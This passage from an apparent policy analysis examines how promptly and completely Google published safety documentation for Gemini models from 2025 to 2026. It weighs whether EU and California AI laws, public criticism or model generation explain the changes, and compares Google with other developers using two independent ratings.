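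- Results: findings from the model's own tests in each severe-risk domain, even if only a verdict
- Methods: how Google ran those tests, in enough detail for a reader to follow
- Outside tests: whether outsiders tested the model for severe risks
- Names: who those outsiders were
- Safeguards: results of attempts to get past the protections against severe misuse
- Reasons: why Google considered the remaining risk acceptable, beyond its verdicts on capability levels
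- Own report: a separate report on severe-risk tests of that model

"Later" means that Google added the item after its first safety document.

| Model | First outside access | First safety document | Days between | Results | Methods | Outside tests | Names | Safeguards | Reasons | Own report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | Later | Later | Later | No | No | No | No |
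| 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in launch post | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | 17 December 2025 | 0 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| 3.1 Pro | February 2026, inside Deep Think | 19 February 2026 | Up to 18 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
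| 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 0 to 3 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 0 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 13 August 2026 | 0 | Yes | No | Unclear | No | No | No | Later |
| 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 0 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, limited | 13 October 2026 | Up to 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |

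The card dates for the six Gemini 3 updates come from Google DeepMind's index, which dates each card to its model's release day. An index date can mark an update instead of first publication, but the card must have existed by then unless Google backdated the entry. The date for 3.5 Flash is a range because the earliest saved copy of its card is from three days after release.

Two cells remain unresolved. Google did not describe the experts in its CBRN tests of 3.7 Flash, so they may or may not have been from outside the company. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent outside testing for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but their headings do not name the testers. Its chapter on loss of control has no such section.

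The gap between a Gemini model's release and its safety documentation fell from 22 days to none by August 2025 and has mostly stayed at none. The two clear exceptions were models that reached a limited group first. Subscribers used 3.1 Pro inside Deep Think before Google announced it, and Argon went to cyber defenders. Google seems to treat the day a model opens widely under its own name as the deadline for its documentation.

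Completeness shows no such trend. Argon's documents have at least six of the seven items and Gemini 3 Pro's have five, not counting the names in the launch post. The release-day cards for the six updates have one item or none. Deep Think's card, published the day before the EU duties began, has four.

This checklist is crude, and in one respect it makes the newer documents look more complete than they are. Google published hacking scores at three levels of difficulty for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at one level for Gemini 3 Pro and at none for 3.1 Pro, yet all three count as having results. The checklist is also too strict for the Flash models, since a model that is no more dangerous than its predecessor needs fewer new tests. The entries for 3.7 Flash cover only its model card, and the framework report that followed probably added some of the missing items.

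### If the clock starts at general availability

Google first defended the Gemini 2.5 Pro release by saying the model was still experimental. Counting from general availability removes most of the improvement, because there was little delay to begin with. Gemini 2.5 Pro would go from the longest gap in the table to the longest lead, because its first card came out about two months before the model became generally available in mid-June 2025. The severe-risk results were also out by then, and the technical report arrived at about the same time.

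The documentation for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro would also be early if measured from general availability, since Google first released both models as previews. Argon's 13-day gap would disappear too if the wider release counts as general availability.

Even if the clock starts at the later date, some lapses remain, including the possible 69-day delay for Gemini 2.0 Flash and the missing model card for Gemini 4 Carbon.

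The date when people outside Google first get access to a model remains the better starting point for judging safety, but anyone who argues that Google became more punctual has to say which starting point they are using.

### Independent ratings of Google

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how openly they describe building, testing and distributing their main model. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 41. Google's score fell by 6 points, placing it in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

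The researchers had changed the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them harder to satisfy, so that drop does not mean Google disclosed six fewer things. Much of the index also concerns matters other than severe risks. Thirty-four of the indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power.

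Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* shows that the Google model scored in the index was Gemini 2.5, so the index is of little use for testing the law's effect. It does record that the model's documents were late, and Stanford HAI's article about the results, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, describes Google as "significantly delayed" in releasing both the model card and the technical report. Klyman, one of the index's authors, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores, and another author reviewed Klyman's contributions.

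A second rating covers Google before and after both laws began to apply. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies from A to F. Hardin (2025) announced the July 2025 edition in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, two weeks before the EU duties began. By December 2025 Google DeepMind had a C, and it had a C again in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July 2026. It scored 2.01 out of 4.3, which placed it third of nine companies.

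For the 2026 edition, seven experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, public evidence up to 3 June and a company survey. Google DeepMind did best on information sharing (B-) and worst on plans for controlling extremely capable AI (D). It got a C+ in risk assessment, the area closest to what a framework report covers. Among other things, the panel recommended that Google adopt measurable thresholds and an independent audit. The panel also found it unclear which body at the company could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

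Google's unchanged C is weak evidence that its documents did not change. The panel also considered factors such as military work and whistleblower protection, and each expert decided how much weight to give the evidence. The June cut-off came before the tests of 3.7 Flash and the long Argon report. The index is also not independent of the law, because one of its information-sharing indicators concerns the EU code of practice. Signing the code could raise a company's grade even if its public documents stayed the same.

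### Did the changes follow the legal dates?

If the duties caused the improvement, it should have come when they began, or somewhat earlier as Google prepared for them. Google took its first substantial step on 28 April 2025, when it added severe-risk results to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. This was more than three months before the EU duties began and five months before California's governor signed SB 53.

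Google began publishing model cards on the day of release with Deep Think, on 1 August 2025. The law more plausibly explains this timing, since the final EU code had been public for three weeks and Google could have been practising compliance. But the EU rules did not yet bind Google for Deep Think or require a public card, and Google had already said in May that it was taking extra time to test for severe risks.

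SB 53 offers the clearer test because it requires developers to publish their results. It took effect on 1 January 2026. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first Pro model after that date, Google published a table, compared with 25 pages for Gemini 3 Pro. The 3.1 Pro model card also lacked the information on outside testers that SB 53 requires, though Google may have kept the model's training below the legal threshold or published the information elsewhere. Even so, if SB 53 were driving Google's public reporting, the documentation should not have become shorter after the law took effect.

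The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Google published results from a full set of tests on 3.7 Flash 11 days later, and its longest safety report in October. Such tests usually take weeks, so Google probably began them before 2 August, perhaps with that date in mind. 3.8 Flash came between the two releases and had none of the seven items, and Carbon came after them and has no card in the index. The threat of fines may have improved what Google sends to the AI Office without much improving what it publishes.

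The content of the documents is better evidence of legal influence than their dates. Entries in the Gemini 3 Pro card correspond to fields on the EU's documentation form, and the Argon report follows the code's list of risks. Google is unlikely to have arrived at both independently.

The Future of Life Institute observed in its 2026 index that, as compliance deadlines approached in the US and the EU, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework. Because five competitors made similar changes as legal deadlines approached, the law is a likely cause, though the index's panel thought the frameworks had "weak teeth".

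### Criticism, dangerous capabilities and competitors

Public criticism explains the events of spring 2025 better than the law does. Google published a model card and severe-risk results within five weeks of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, although critics may only have sped up work the company had already promised.

Google already knew how to write model cards and was doing so before the duties began. Google DeepMind's index lists seven cards for Gemma, its family of smaller open models, dated 25 February 2025, a month before the Gemini 2.5 Pro release. The index has more than 50 entries, including one for EmbeddingGemma, which turns text into numbers for search and is unlikely to count as a general-purpose model under the EU rules. In 2025, Google changed how soon it published cards for its most capable models.

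Criticism worked again in February 2026, when Google promised results for the upgraded Deep Think after a public complaint. It has been less effective at improving what the documents contain. A missing threshold score is harder to turn into a story than a missing card, which anyone can notice and a journalist can easily ask about. Zvi complained at length about absent figures in the Gemini 3 Pro report, and the document for the next Pro model included fewer figures.

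Another possibility is that Google wrote more because its models became more dangerous. Google DeepMind's own rules require a safety case before the external launch of a model at a critical level, and once that work exists, publishing some of it on release day takes little extra work. Deep Think fits this explanation, since it has a 20-page card and Google could not rule out that it had reached the CBRN level.

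Argon fits too. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google initially kept the model from the public to prevent misuse by hackers, and that it was voluntarily giving the US government early access. Google's worry about misuse gave it good reason to test its safeguards thoroughly and, once that worry was public, to publish the results.

But the explanation doesn't fit several models in between. Google published a full report on release day for Gemini 3 Pro, which had crossed one alert threshold, but only a table for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had crossed two. It also published less about Gemini 3.1 Pro than about Gemini 3 Pro, although 3.1 Pro was better at cyberattacks.

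Competitors' practice probably mattered less. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for one of its products in early 2025, so Google was not catching up with a faster industry. Wan and colleagues found that five large members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all finished in the middle of their index. They suggest these companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little incentive to stand out. That could explain why Google quickly corrected an embarrassing delay but did not keep adding detail afterward. It does not explain the Argon report, which goes well beyond what was needed to avoid embarrassment.

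### New generations and updates

A simpler explanation for the pattern in the checklist is that Google treated new generations differently from updates. Gemini 3 Pro and Argon each opened a new generation, and they were the only models in the table with their own severe-risk report when Google released them widely. The six models between them were updates, and each got a card.

Google adopted this approach before either law applied, promising in May 2025 to publish one technical report for each model family rather than for each model. Deep Think is the main exception because of its possible CBRN capability. Gemini 3.7 Flash is a partial exception because its report came after release.

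Comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 with Argon in autumn 2026 therefore exaggerates the trend. Both were major releases, and Argon's documents are far better. If the comparison had stopped at 3.8 Flash, six weeks before the Argon report, Google would have seemed to publish less than it did for Deep Think.

The laws compete with this explanation less directly than criticism does, because Google could follow them and still document its updates briefly. Under the EU code, developers can do less when a model is similarly safe to an earlier one, and SB 53 lets them define what counts as a substantial modification. The laws may even have made brief documentation easier to defend.

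Criticism was probably the main reason Google stopped publishing late, though preparation for the EU code may have helped. Since then, completeness has depended mostly on whether a release was a new generation or an update. The law has most clearly affected what the longer documents cover and how Google organises them. It may also have made the Argon report longer, since Argon arrived soon after enforcement began, but Argon was also a new generation with worrying cyber capabilities, and one release is not enough to separate the three causes.

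### What other developers published under the same duties

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta face the same two laws for any model large enough to be covered. Meta declined to sign the EU code in July 2025, but the AI Act still applies to it. The two indexes allow a rough comparison:

| Developer | Transparency index, change from 2024 to 2025 | Safety index, December 2025 | Safety index, July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
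|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −5 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | −14 | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google | −6 | C | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | −29 | D | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | First scored in 2025 | D | F | D- | D |

Meta improved and xAI slipped, though the companies at the bottom should have gained the most if the duties had pulled everyone towards a common standard. Meta released Llama 4, its main model of 2025, without a technical report, according to Stanford HAI. By mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with a safety framework that explained its risks and threat models in more detail. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The panel criticised it for having no data on how well its models could do AI research and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

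xAI's own documents are less discouraging than its grade, which also reflects matters such as the harm its products cause. TIME had reported that the company published no safety report for Grok 4, but xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has a date of 20 August. In it, xAI disclosed that the model's biology skills significantly exceeded those of human experts. It also admitted that it had not tested for radiological or nuclear risks, and reported that outside testers had found the model less capable than a human professional at carrying out complete cyberattacks. A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) described safety tests that the company had run before releasing a cheaper version.

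After SB 53 took effect, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) included a section on the release process. xAI had given outside evaluators an early version to test when the model refuses requests, and the reported results were for the final version unless otherwise noted. xAI had already reported outside testing in the Grok 4 card, before the law existed, so SB 53 doesn't readily explain this disclosure.

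The highest-ranked companies differ in ways the laws do not explain. The safety index ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because it runs a broader set of tests and works with a wider range of outside testers. It also recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely, instead of afterwards. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and a description of how its models should behave, which neither law generally requires. Wan and colleagues had already found that Anthropic disclosed almost everything OpenAI disclosed, and more, so its lead predates the duties.

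These comparisons can rule out the strong claim that the duties were enough to make companies equally open, but they cannot show what Google would have published without the duties. All five developers became subject to them at the same time, leaving no unaffected developer to compare Google with. Small changes in the grades are also unreliable because the institute added two indicators in 2026.

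A more convincing test would compare two models that one company released in the same few months, one just above SB 53's training-compute threshold and one just below it. If the model above the threshold consistently had fuller documents, the law would be a good explanation. Outsiders cannot run that test on Gemini because Google does not disclose in its model cards how much computing power it used to train each model.
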